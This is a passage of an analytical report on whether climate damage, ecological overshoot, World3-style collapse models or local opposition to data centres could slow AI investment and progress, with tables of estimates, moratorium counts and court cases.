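Except for the actuaries' warning, these losses are measured against a world without further warming, so the economy could still grow. If output would otherwise have risen by 3% a year from 2024, a 28% loss would still leave it 55% larger in 2050 than in 2024. Growth would average 1.7% a year, which is slow but far from collapse.

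### What a poorer world would spend on AI

If AI investment stayed at a fixed share of world output and output grew by 3% a year, that investment would rise from about $1 trillion a year now to $1.3 trillion in 2035. A loss of GDP would reduce AI investment by the same percentage.

Better chips would make up for a modest loss fairly quickly, since a dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year. If climate damage removes a fraction *L* of the money, the computing power that a year's investment can buy falls behind by

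delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *L*)) ÷ ln(1.49)

| Loss of GDP in 2035 | AI investment at a fixed share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.30 trillion | None |
| 1% | $1.29 trillion | 9 days |
| 12% | $1.15 trillion | 4 months |
| 20% | $1.04 trillion | 7 months |
| 50% | $0.65 trillion | 21 months |

So even the high estimates imply a delay of only a few months by 2035, if AI's share of output holds.

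But investment usually falls much more than output in a crisis. In 2009, US GDP fell by less than 3%, while private investment fell by more than a fifth. AI investment is especially vulnerable because so much of it depends on profits expected years from now. Rebuilding after disasters could also raise interest rates or absorb government money. If GDP were 20% lower and AI's share halved, AI investment would be $0.52 trillion, and the delay would grow to about 2.3 years.

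The share could also rise. Companies would keep buying AI that clearly saved them money, and governments might fund it for military reasons. Research can continue through a very deep slump. American manufacturers' laboratories employed about 6,000 scientists and engineers in 1927 and about 11,000 in 1933, near the bottom of the Great Depression.

AI investment would have to be 98% lower to delay transformative AI by ten years. That figure may overstate how well AI progress could withstand a slump, because chip sales pay for the research that improves chips. If a slump slowed that improvement to 20% a year, an 84% drop in investment would be enough. Gradual warming is very unlikely to cause either drop, but a sudden economic collapse might.

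### Tipping points and sudden shocks

Some parts of the climate system may have tipping points, beyond which a change continues even if warming stops. Trust and colleagues cite a warning that the danger zone begins at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Warming averaged 1.4°C over the past decade. They also think the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases is higher than most scientists' central estimate, which would make 2°C of warming likely before 2050.

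The dates in this table are early ones, and many scientists expect the two tipping points later or not at all this century.

| Event | Earliest credible start | Time for the main effects to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | Late 2030s | About 50 years, possibly as few as 15 |
| Amazon dieback | 2040s, if 2°C is enough | 50 to 200 years |
| Crop failures in several major regions | Any year | Weeks for prices, a year or two for supplies |
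| Climate-related war or financial crisis | Any year | Days to months |

**The Atlantic circulation.** The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm water north and keeps Europe mild. Melting ice in Greenland adds fresh water, which is less dense than salt water and could stop the current from sinking and returning south. Europe would then become much colder and tropical rainfall would shift, which would severely harm farming.

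Scientists disagree about whether and when the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents, will collapse. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had medium confidence that it would not collapse before 2100. Two years later, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for warning signs in Atlantic surface temperatures since 1870 and estimated a collapse between 2025 and 2095. Their method assumes a tipping point is approaching and surface temperatures are a good stand-in for the current's strength, which scientists have measured continuously only since 2004. In 2025, Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions. The current weakened in the simulations, but winds over the Southern Ocean kept it from collapsing completely.

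Even if a collapse began in the late 2030s, its worst effects would probably take decades to develop. The collapse would affect AI mainly through Europe's economy. ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, is in the Netherlands, but colder winters would not stop production there. Political disorder in Europe would be a greater danger.

Trees in the Amazon release moisture that falls again as rain farther inland. Deforestation and heat can break this cycle and turn forest into grassland. In a 2022 review of tipping points, Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 3.5°C of warming, with a range of 2°C to 6°C. Deforestation could lower the threshold. Flores and colleagues found in 2024 that 10% to 47% of the forest could face enough combined stress by 2050 to risk this change.

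Amazon dieback would be terrible for South America and add perhaps 0.1°C to 0.2°C to global warming, but it would have little direct effect on AI. Although Brazil gets about half its electricity from hydropower, which depends on rain the forest helps produce, it has only 35 of the 2,595 planned data centres in XDI's survey.

**Crop failures.** Several major farming regions could have bad harvests in the same year, and governments could make the shortage worse by banning exports. Russia banned grain exports after a heat wave in 2010, and wheat prices roughly doubled within months. A British and American task force estimated in 2015 that by 2040, a once-a-century food shock could happen every 30 years or more often.

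Rich countries could still buy food. Taiwan produces only about a third of the calories its people eat, but it could outbid poorer importers, as its chipmakers did for helium. Most of the people who couldn't afford food would be in poor countries, where hunger could bring down governments and start wars.

**War and financial crisis** can act quickly enough to affect AI before the mid-2030s, but climate change would usually be only one of their causes. In a 2019 study, Mach and colleagues asked experts how much climate had influenced armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts' estimates ranged from 3% to 20% of the risk, and they judged poverty and weak government to be much more influential. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would be the worst case for AI. Climate disasters could raise tensions there, but the main causes of those tensions are political.

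A financial crisis could begin with insurance. Trust and colleagues report that insured losses from natural disasters rose from $77 billion in 2015 to $145 billion in 2024, and could reach $250 billion by 2035. These sums are small beside world output, but if insurers leave whole regions, banks could stop lending against homes there and property values could fall. In 2008, losses on American mortgages spread through banks around the world in a similar way. Trust and colleagues cite a severe scenario from a British financial forum in which climate and nature shocks shrink world GDP by 15% to 20% in five years. An actual fall of that size would hurt investment much more than a slow loss of growth, and most AI funding could disappear for several years.

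Efforts to cool the planet could create another sudden shock. Aircraft could spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere, but the cooling would fade soon after the flights stopped. If countries had kept emitting greenhouse gases, decades of warming that the particles had masked would arrive quickly. Since that danger takes decades to build up, it could not halt AI in the 2030s.

### The "climate endgame" debate

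In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers neglect the worst outcomes and study warming above 3°C too little given how likely it is. Most risk assessments also treat each hazard separately, although one disaster can cause another. A drought might raise food prices, which might cause riots and then a war that interrupts trade. Societies weakened by climate damage might also recover less well from an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic. Kemp and colleagues call for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

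Burgess and colleagues replied that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme warming. Thousands of studies use a scenario with very high emissions, which now looks implausible because coal use has not grown as the scenario assumed. They also worried that exaggerating the danger leads to bad policy and despair. Kemp and colleagues answered that using a high-emissions scenario is different from studying how a society might collapse.

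Many studies of extreme heat are of little use for judging the risk of cascading disasters. XDI's projections to 2100, for example, use the very-high-emissions scenario but model damage and lost working time at data centres, not wars or banking crises. The risk to AI remains uncertain, because nobody has a reliable probability for a chain of disasters that begins with a failed harvest and ends with a blockade of Taiwan. But most of the neglected research concerns warming above 3°C, which is unlikely before the second half of the century. A cascade that stalled AI in the 2030s would have to begin at temperatures only slightly higher than today's.

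## Do models of ecological overshoot predict a collapse in time to matter?

Oil depletion, scarce minerals and a warmer climate could do more damage together than any of them alone. Researchers study the combined pressure in three ways: the ecological footprint, the planetary boundaries and the computer model World3. Only World3 gives dates for an industrial decline. Such a decline would threaten AI more than any single shortage, because it would hurt chip-making, electricity and investment at once.

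### The ecological footprint

Global Footprint Network adds up the productive land and sea that people need for food, timber and fibre, for buildings and roads, and for absorbing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. It then compares this demand with the planet's biocapacity, the amount that ecosystems can supply. In 2026, demand is 1.73 times biocapacity. Global Footprint Network's *About Earth Overshoot Day* explains how the organisation turns this ratio into a date:

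365 × biocapacity ÷ footprint = 365 ÷ 1.73 = 211

The 211th day of the year is 30 July. The date expresses the size of the overshoot and is not a forecast of when anything will fail.

Earth Overshoot Day can also move because the data are revised. It fell on 24 July in 2025 and 30 July in 2026. Global Footprint Network's *How the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Was Calculated* (2026) attributes the later date to revised data, mainly a higher estimate of how much carbon the oceans absorb. The revisions moved the date eight days later, while real growth in overshoot moved it two days earlier.

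Carbon makes up 61% of the footprint, or about 1.06 Earths. The rest comes to 0.67 Earths, less than the planet can supply, so on these accounts the world is in overshoot only because it burns fossil fuels. World totals can hide overfished seas and overused forests, but the headline figure is mostly another measure of the climate problem. It leaves out copper and helium, and it counts oil only through the carbon emitted by burning it.

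### The planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries cover nine natural processes that keep the Earth stable. For each, scientists choose one or more measurable quantities, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and set a limit beyond which they think the risk of serious change begins to rise. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026), an annual assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), finds that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

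Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* that four of the seven transgressed boundaries are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, and synthetic substances such as plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a lower zone of increasing risk. The ozone layer and airborne particles are still within their limits, and both have improved over the past decade.

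A proposal from November 2026 for a tenth boundary, covering the world's ice and snow, shows how scientists set these limits. They put the boundary at the edge of the range of ice levels during the Holocene, the stable period since the last ice age in which civilisation developed. For sea ice this is 19.8 million square kilometres, compared with 16.5 million in 2024, according to Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026). The scientists call their limits precautionary and provisional. The calculation doesn't include harvests, factories or trade, so it can't show when any of these would decline.

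*Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026) quotes Boris Sakschewski, a lead author of the 2026 assessment, as saying that the risk of "large-scale, persistent and potentially irreversible change is increasing". When scientists proposed the framework in 2009, they judged that people had already crossed three boundaries, and the world economy has grown a great deal since. The crossings may still prove very harmful, since ice sheets and forests can take decades or centuries to respond. But we cannot tell from a count of crossed boundaries whether industrial output will fall in 2030, in 2080 or at all.

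Some researchers use the boundaries to argue for restraining AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose caps on resource use, partly because they fear that advanced AI could make the economy grow explosively and overwhelm any efficiency gains. They worry that environmental limits won't stop AI soon enough.

### How World3 produces a collapse

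Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3 for the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. They used system dynamics, a method the engineer Jay Forrester had developed for studying feedback and delays. World3 simulates the world as a single region from 1900 to 2100.

The model keeps running totals, which modellers call stocks, of people, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. At each step, the computer works out how much each stock gains and loses. In the standard run, which continues historical trends with no new policies, this leads to collapse as follows:

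1. Factories produce goods, and people invest some of the output in more factories. Capital therefore grows exponentially, and so does the population.
2. Industry uses up non-renewable resources, which the model treats as one pool of fuels and minerals.
3. The best deposits go first, so industry has to devote a growing share of its capital to extracting poorer ones.
4. Less capital remains for making everything else, and output available for investment falls.
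5. Old machines keep wearing out. Once they wear out faster than investment replaces them, the stock of capital shrinks and output falls further.
6. Farms get less machinery and fertiliser, and health services get less money. Food production falls, deaths rise and the population declines.

The third step resembles a falling energy return on investment, but covers minerals as well as fuels. The table shows its effect, using the original model's relationship between resources and extraction. Suppose the world has 300 units of capital, which could make 100 units of goods a year if extraction used none of it. People invest 30% of output, and capital lasts 14 years, as in the original model, so about 21 units of capital wear out each year.

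| Resources left | Capital used for extraction | Output | Investment | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 95 | 28.5 | +7 |
| 50% | 10% | 90 | 27 | +6 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 | 24 | +3 |
| 30% | 50% | 50 | 15 | −6 |
| 20% | 70% | 30 | 9 | −12 |

In the model, growth turns into decline while more than a third of the resources are still in the ground. The turn is sudden because the share of capital needed for extraction rises from 20% to 50% as the remaining resources fall from 40% to 30%. The modellers chose that curve, and nobody has measured it for the whole world because nobody has yet seen the world economy with so few resources left.

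Other scenarios change the assumptions. With twice the resources, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse instead. Very fast technological progress prevents a collapse, but the cost of the technology eventually causes a milder decline. Output and welfare stabilise only if people also choose smaller families and limit industrial growth.

### How well the scenarios fit the data

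Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data available in 2019. The comparison covered ten variables, including population, food per person, industrial output and pollution. One of its tests looked at how far each scenario was from the latest figure and from its recent rate of change. The other measured the typical error over the period since 1990:

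error = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of data

An error of 0.1 means the model typically misses by about 10% of the average value. Herrington accepted errors of up to 20%, or 50% for rates of change, and counted how often each scenario came closest. Ties counted for every scenario involved.

Earlier comparisons by the researcher Graham Turner had favoured the standard run. In Herrington's comparison, the fast-technology scenario most often fit the data best, followed by the one with doubled resources. Growth stops within roughly a decade of 2020 in both scenarios, but collapse follows only in the one with doubled resources.

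Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and changed the model to fit the data. They selected 35 parameters, such as how long machines last, and compared the model with eight sets of data covering up to 50 years. Their program tried different values for one parameter at a time, kept the value that gave the smallest overall error, and repeated the process until further changes barely reduced the error.

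| Scenario | What happens | Times closest (Herrington) | Overall error (Nebel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 | 0.332 |
| Doubled resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 | 0.347 |
| Fast technology | Moderate decline | 7 | not tested |
| Stabilised world | No collapse | 3 | not tested |
| Recalibrated model | Collapse from resource depletion | not tested | 0.272 |

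The recalibrated model reduces the standard run's error by 18%. In its projection, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, and the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030. Pollution peaks only near the end of the century.

Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116. The largest listed change raises the lifetime of industrial capital from 2 years to about 15, but the original model used 14, so this mostly restores the old value. The recalibrated model also fits the data on human welfare only half as well as the standard run. A program that adjusts this many parameters can reduce total error without making the model more realistic.

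Nebel and colleagues (2023) warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable. Either depletion or pollution causes the collapse, and these two quantities are the hardest to compare with real data. The 2023 study used carbon dioxide to represent all pollution and fossil fuels to represent all non-renewable resources. An earlier recalibration by Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) had the same difficulty. Despite such warnings, the newsletter article *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* describes the 2023 study as an attempt to predict a date for the collapse.

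### Why a good fit is weak evidence of collapse

World3's scenarios were very similar until about 2020, so earlier data can't show which one the world is following. In Herrington's results for human welfare, the standard run was 4% below the latest figure, the doubled-resources scenario 2% below, and the other two 1% below, even though the four scenarios have completely different endings.

Small differences therefore decided some of the closest fits. The fast-technology scenario was the closest fit for welfare because its recent rate of change was off by 40%, within the 50% allowance, while the doubled-resources scenario was off by 62%. Herrington cautions that another year of data could reverse this result. The tally also gives every variable the same weight. A commenter in *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* objected that pollution and education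 spending are not equally important to whether civilisation collapses.

The comparisons mostly test whether World3 reproduces a period of growth. Many models with no limits to growth would also reproduce it, because population and output were rising fairly smoothly. The case for a collapse depends on what the model does after the peak, and there are no data to check that part against.

Events since 2023 provide a better test, though a short one. The world economy was still growing in 2025, when oil and coal use both reached records. This doesn't fit an industrial peak in about 2023, but it doesn't rule out a collapse later in the decade. Nebel and colleagues suggested that declines in human welfare and education around 2020 might be signs that growth was ending. The Covid-19 pandemic is a simpler explanation, and they acknowledge that World3 can't reproduce such short-term events.

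### Prices, substitutes and the modellers' replies

Economists objected from the start that World3 has no prices. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that as a resource became scarce, its price would rise, and people would use less of it or find a substitute. He also expected regulations and taxes to restrain pollution.

Renewable energy has made this objection stronger. In the fast-technology and stabilised-world scenarios, industry uses resources more efficiently but can't replace non-renewable resources with renewable ones, as the commenter on the forum pointed out. Growth has to end eventually in a model where people can only slow the depletion of a finite stock. Leaving out substitution was reasonable in 1972, but it is a serious fault now that solar power is growing so quickly.

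The modellers reply that technology alone did not prevent a decline in their model, even with very fast progress, because removing one limit let the economy grow until it reached another. Their fast-technology scenario assumes that technology improves by 4% a year, enough to cut pollution by 48% between 2000 and 2040. Herrington adds that actual prices don't reflect the full cost of pollution and depletion, and cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including indirect ones, amount to 6.4% of world GDP.

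That reply works better for pollution than for resources. A mining company that runs short of good ore has to pay more, and so do its customers, whereas someone who emits carbon dioxide often pays nothing for the damage. A collapse from pollution is therefore more plausible than one from depletion, but the direct evidence on climate damage suggests a slower process. Even Bilal and Känzig's high estimate implies that the world economy would keep growing up to 2050, though more slowly.

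In 1973 William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate change, criticised this kind of modelling as "measurement without data" because Forrester had not estimated the equations from historical statistics. After the modellers updated their book in 1992, Nordhaus argued that they still left out much of how economies and inventors respond to scarcity.

Forrester replied that Nordhaus had treated curved relationships as straight lines and compared quantities in different units. He added that the model was meant to explore how policies and feedbacks interact, not to make exact forecasts. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) argue that later data have largely overturned the early criticisms. But most of those data come from years when every scenario showed growth, so they can't settle a dispute about the decline.

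Critics also found in the 1970s that small changes to some parameters greatly altered the results. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) calls World3 a "model of ideas" that its creators presented as something more scientific. Turner later repeated the critics' changes and found that the results shifted, but the model still overshot and collapsed. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) describes the same disagreement, in which critics doubt long-term predictions from such a model and supporters stress that most runs end in collapse. The agreement between runs shows that collapse follows from the model's structure, but not that the real economy has the same structure.

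Critics have sometimes been unfair too. The downturn comes after 2000 in every scenario graph in the 1972 book, but a popular claim is that the book predicted the world would run out of resources by 1990.

World3's modellers designed it to show patterns of behaviour, not to predict what will happen in a particular year, and they say that the steepness of a decline has no predictive value. Nebel and colleagues consider the model's relationships valid only while the economy is growing, because people would reorganise their societies during a collapse. In 2012, Jørgen Randers, one of the original modellers, used a different model to forecast that the world economy would stagnate around the middle of the century and then decline without collapsing. The Earth4All model, which Randers and other researchers built for the book's 50th anniversary, adds regions and social tension and no longer focuses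 on sharp declines.

World3 can therefore support a warning that growth may end this century, but it is poor evidence for a collapse before the mid-2030s. It also has no separate sectors for electricity or chips, so even if world industrial output began to fall in 2030, the model could not show whether chip production would fall too or whether chip-makers would outbid other industries for the remaining output.

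### Adding AI to World3

Guliyeva and colleagues tested whether World3 could represent the growth of data centres. The original model has two sources of long-lasting pollution, industry and farming, and they added AI as a third. They assumed that part of industrial output goes to AI, then multiplied that spending by estimates of the carbon emissions and electronic waste it causes.

Compared with the standard run, pollution peaked slightly later and 4% higher, and was 45% higher in 2100. The 45% figure is large partly because pollution in the standard run had fallen a long way by then. Humanity's ecological footprint was about 11% larger at the end of the century.

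The result was bound to go in this direction, because they added a source of pollution and changed nothing else. They call the work a proof of concept and warn that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. Their version leaves out the minerals and land that AI uses and any productivity gains it brings. It models how AI might worsen overshoot, whereas the stall argument needs a model of how overshoot would limit AI. They did not run a scenario in which shortages of raw materials or legal limits hold AI back, but suggest that future researchers do.

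In *Limits to AI Growth*, Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) apply system dynamics by drawing diagrams of cause and effect based on common patterns, without a numerical model. In the "limits to growth" pattern, success attracts more investment until the system approaches the most its surroundings can support, and growth levels off. "Overshoot and collapse" is worse because growth also damages the surroundings, which lowers the limit. For example, a data centre might drain the water supply that it and the nearby town both need.

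Bhardwaj and colleagues identify several barriers to AI's growth, including diminishing returns from larger models, a shortage of training data, weak profits, limited power supplies and public opposition. Most of these are not ecological limits. They argue that companies can get around barriers only temporarily, and often do so by passing the damage on to other people. This fairly describes a company that runs gas turbines beside a town while it waits for a grid connection. But their diagrams contain no quantities or dates, so they can't distinguish a barrier that lasts six months from one that lasts ten years. The paper, published in January 2025, cited a 27 MW training run as evidence of AI's demand for power. The largest AI data centre now approaches 1 GW, so limited power supplies have not yet stopped growth.

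### How soon would exponential growth reach a limit?

Nachtrieb and Smith's 2026 system dynamics paper does contain dates. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post that quotes it at length, gives the central formula:

*t* = *k* ÷ *r*

Here *r* is the yearly growth rate, and *k* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use must grow to reach a limit. If energy use must double, *k* is 0.69, and reaching the limit takes about 23 years at 3% growth and 4.6 years at 15%.

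One limit in the paper is the point at which waste heat from human energy use would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. All the energy people use ends up as heat, so greater efficiency can't remove this limit if total energy use keeps rising. Nachtrieb and Smith give this limit a *k* of about 10, which means 22,000 times today's energy use. At 15% growth a year, reaching it would take 67 years.

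People could not survive anything close to that temperature, so a lower limit is more useful. Scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. Waste heat would have the same effect at nearly 60,000 exajoules a year, about 100 times the energy people use now.

| Increase in energy use | Doublings | Time at 3% growth | Time at 15% growth |
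|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 23 years | 4.6 years |
| 100 times (about 3°C of warming from waste heat) | 6.6 | 154 years | 31 years |
| 22,000 times (boiling point) | 14.4 | 333 years | 67 years |

The arithmetic is right, but the 15% column applies AI's growth rate to all the energy people use. Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% from the recent growth of AI's electricity use, and they say AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The IEA gives that share for all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Data centres used about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, while the whole world used roughly 600 exajoules of primary energy. If the 15% annual growth applied only to data centres, waste heat would take about 70 years to reach the 3°C level and more than a century to reach the boiling point.

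Nachtrieb and Smith also project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. To go from 1.5% to half of the total, AI's use must grow 66-fold relative to other uses, which has a *k* of 4.2. At 15% growth a year this takes 28 years, until 2052, but only if other electricity use stays flat. If other uses grow by 3% a year, AI's use grows by 12% a year relative to them, and the date moves to 2059.

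In the near term, 15% is too low for AI, since electricity use at AI-focused data centres is growing much faster. But a limit on electricity would end this growth without taking away the supply that AI developers already had.

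## Could environmental policy or public opposition slow AI?

People can block a data centre long before the fuel, water or copper for it runs out. A town council can deny a permit or declare a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects. Regulators can charge large users more for electricity, limit the water they take or restrict their emissions. Voters can remove officials who approve unpopular projects. AI companies could outbid other buyers for helium during the 2026 shortage, but they can't overcome a town's vote against a data centre in the same way.

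### Projects blocked or delayed

The most widely quoted counts of US opposition to data centers come from Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI company 10a Labs. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed data center projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found almost as much disruption in the next three months. The table adds second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and earlier counts of opposition groups from Fortune (2026).

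| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Dozens | At least $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The 45 projects in the second quarter were more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking then. But the totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. Counts of cancellations alone are much smaller. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline listed only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the news site Heatmap found cancellations had quadrupled in 2025, but local people were contesting only about 99 of 770 planned projects.

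These headline figures are in dollars, so the capacity affected can only be estimated roughly. Projects worth $198 billion were blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the price of a complete AI data centre, that is 4.4 GW. But developers often announce only the cost of the buildings and power equipment. If that is a third of the full price, the affected capacity is about 13 GW. According to the American Public Power Association, American developers had disclosed plans for 241 GW by the end of 2025 and were actively developing a third of it, or about 80 GW. Opposition in those six months therefore blocked or delayed roughly 5% to 17% of the capacity under active development.

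### What people object to

Only some of the objections to data centres are environmental. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters worry about water, noise, heavy land use and pressure on local grids. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over pollution and utility costs, and notes that Black environmental organisers have fought this battle for years.

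Other opponents think the deal is unfair. One resident told local media that utility customers, not developers, pay for grid improvements made for data centres. In Texas, a community organiser said rural people had noticed that officials were closing their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. The state's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion. The IEA adds that surveys increasingly show concern about AI's effects on jobs and society, which has little to do with any particular site.

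The reason for an objection affects whether a developer can do anything about it:

| Objection | Type | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | Environmental | Cooling without water, or recycled water |
| Air pollution and noise | Environmental | Cleaner generators, more distance from homes |
| Electricity bills | Economic | Tariffs that charge data centres for grid upgrades |
| Tax breaks | Economic | Ending them, or paying the town directly |
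| Job losses or distrust of AI | AI itself | Little that one developer can offer |

Developers say data centres bring jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. Boyle Construction, which is helping to build a data centre in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, says it is a local company that wants to be a good neighbour and will try to meet newer zoning rules that don't apply to its project. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that President Trump said communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

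Whether data centers raise electricity bills depends on the local grid. The IEA finds that where a grid has spare supply, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs. Where supply is tight, such a customer can require the utility to build new plants and lines, which may raise prices for everyone. Much of the American grid has little spare capacity, so opponents' fear of higher bills is reasonable.

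### Moratoriums

Local moratoriums have spread quickly. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) found at least 222 in 30 states by April 2026. Of those with a recorded date, 59 were from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026. Communities adopted another 80 in June, according to *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a survey of the disputes by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Most of the moratoriums are on data centres, but the counts also include bans on solar farms, wind turbines and batteries. Local opposition can therefore hold back both data centres and the clean power they might use.

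Most moratoriums are pauses while officials write rules (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Bommarito finds that courts most often uphold pauses of six months to a year. A few moratoriums last much longer. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres through 2031 to protect its water supply, although nobody had proposed one there.

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts projects over 50 MW for up to a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. Large users were seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections in the state at the time, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The order stopped far less than that, and Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting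 $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at about $10 billion. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it.

A pause in Texas may matter more, since the state has the most planned capacity. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted new grid connections for data centres until the state had audited them, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Developers can avoid some of the effect by generating power on site.

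The federal government is trying to speed up construction. Arnold & Porter describe new rules that let developers start building the non-polluting parts of a plant before they have an air permit. The Justice Department has also asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, about more than 33 gas turbines at an xAI data centre. The department cited national security, because xAI supports military operations, but didn't argue that the turbines were legal.

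### The November 2026 elections

Voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Many of the year's measures banned sites that use more than 25 MW, a fortieth of what the largest AI data centres use. Others were advisory.

The result exaggerates how hostile the country is, because most of the measures came from petitions by residents who already opposed data centres. No state held a statewide vote. Campaigners in Ohio tried to put a ban in the state constitution but missed the deadline for collecting 413,487 signatures, and now hope for a vote in November 2027. Even so, polls suggest broad opposition. McGuireWoods cites a finding that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own communities, and Trapnell reports that 71% of Ohioans favour a temporary ban on building more.

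Several winning candidates for governor had also called for pauses. The opinion piece *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) names Gina Hinojosa in Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine. Democrats won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue. A political fund backed by AI investors spent millions of dollars on races around the country, with little success.

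Whether data centres decided any of these races is less clear. Ruddock notes that voters were also angry about the cost of living, corruption and immigration enforcement. Before the election, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found limited evidence that the issue consistently determines who wins. The new governors have not yet taken office, and those who called for a pause while campaigning may not order one.

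### What the courts have done

American courts usually uphold a moratorium if the local government had a plausible public reason for it. Virginia and Pennsylvania are exceptions, because local governments there have no power to impose one. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, instead ended developers' automatic right to build in certain areas and began reviewing projects individually.

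Developers have a stronger case if they got their permits before the rules changed. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 MW in November, although the city had already approved a 250 MW project by the property company Prologis. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that Prologis sued nine days after the vote, arguing that Ohio law protects its existing permits and the $42 million it has spent. In Bethlehem, planners approved Boyle's project under the old rules because the developers had applied before the city tightened them.

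Other legal challenges to local bans have had mixed results. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after a developer sued (K&L Gates, *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause*, 2026). A North Carolina judge exempted a planned 750 MW cryptocurrency mining site from a one-year county ban (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). But a federal court largely dismissed a developer's suit against Nashville's moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*).

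Residents have won cases too. Arnold & Porter report that a Virginia court threw out three zoning changes for data centres because the county had not properly notified the public. In Oregon, Amazon agreed to a reported $20.5 million settlement over claims that cooling water had added nitrates to local drinking water. These cases can delay a project or make it more expensive, but each affects only one place.

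### Climate pledges and emissions limits

Climate policy could restrict many data centres at once, but this would do little to reduce emissions. The IEA projects that data centres will emit 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, double today's level but only about 2% of emissions from electricity. A government that wanted to cut emissions quickly would achieve much more by closing old coal plants.

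AI's share of emissions could be higher if AI grows faster than the IEA expects. RAND's upper projection for 2030 implies 1,700 to 2,900 TWh of electricity a year. If gas generators supplied all of it, at 0.48 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes a year. That is 6% to 10% of what the world's power plants emit today, enough to make AI a much more tempting target for environmental policy.

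Technology companies set their own emissions targets before the AI boom, and growth has made those targets much harder to meet. Google aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030, but its emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level, according to its 2025 environmental report. Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but its emissions rose 23% between 2020 and 2024. Amazon, which has a net-zero target for 2040, reported a 6% rise in emissions in 2024.

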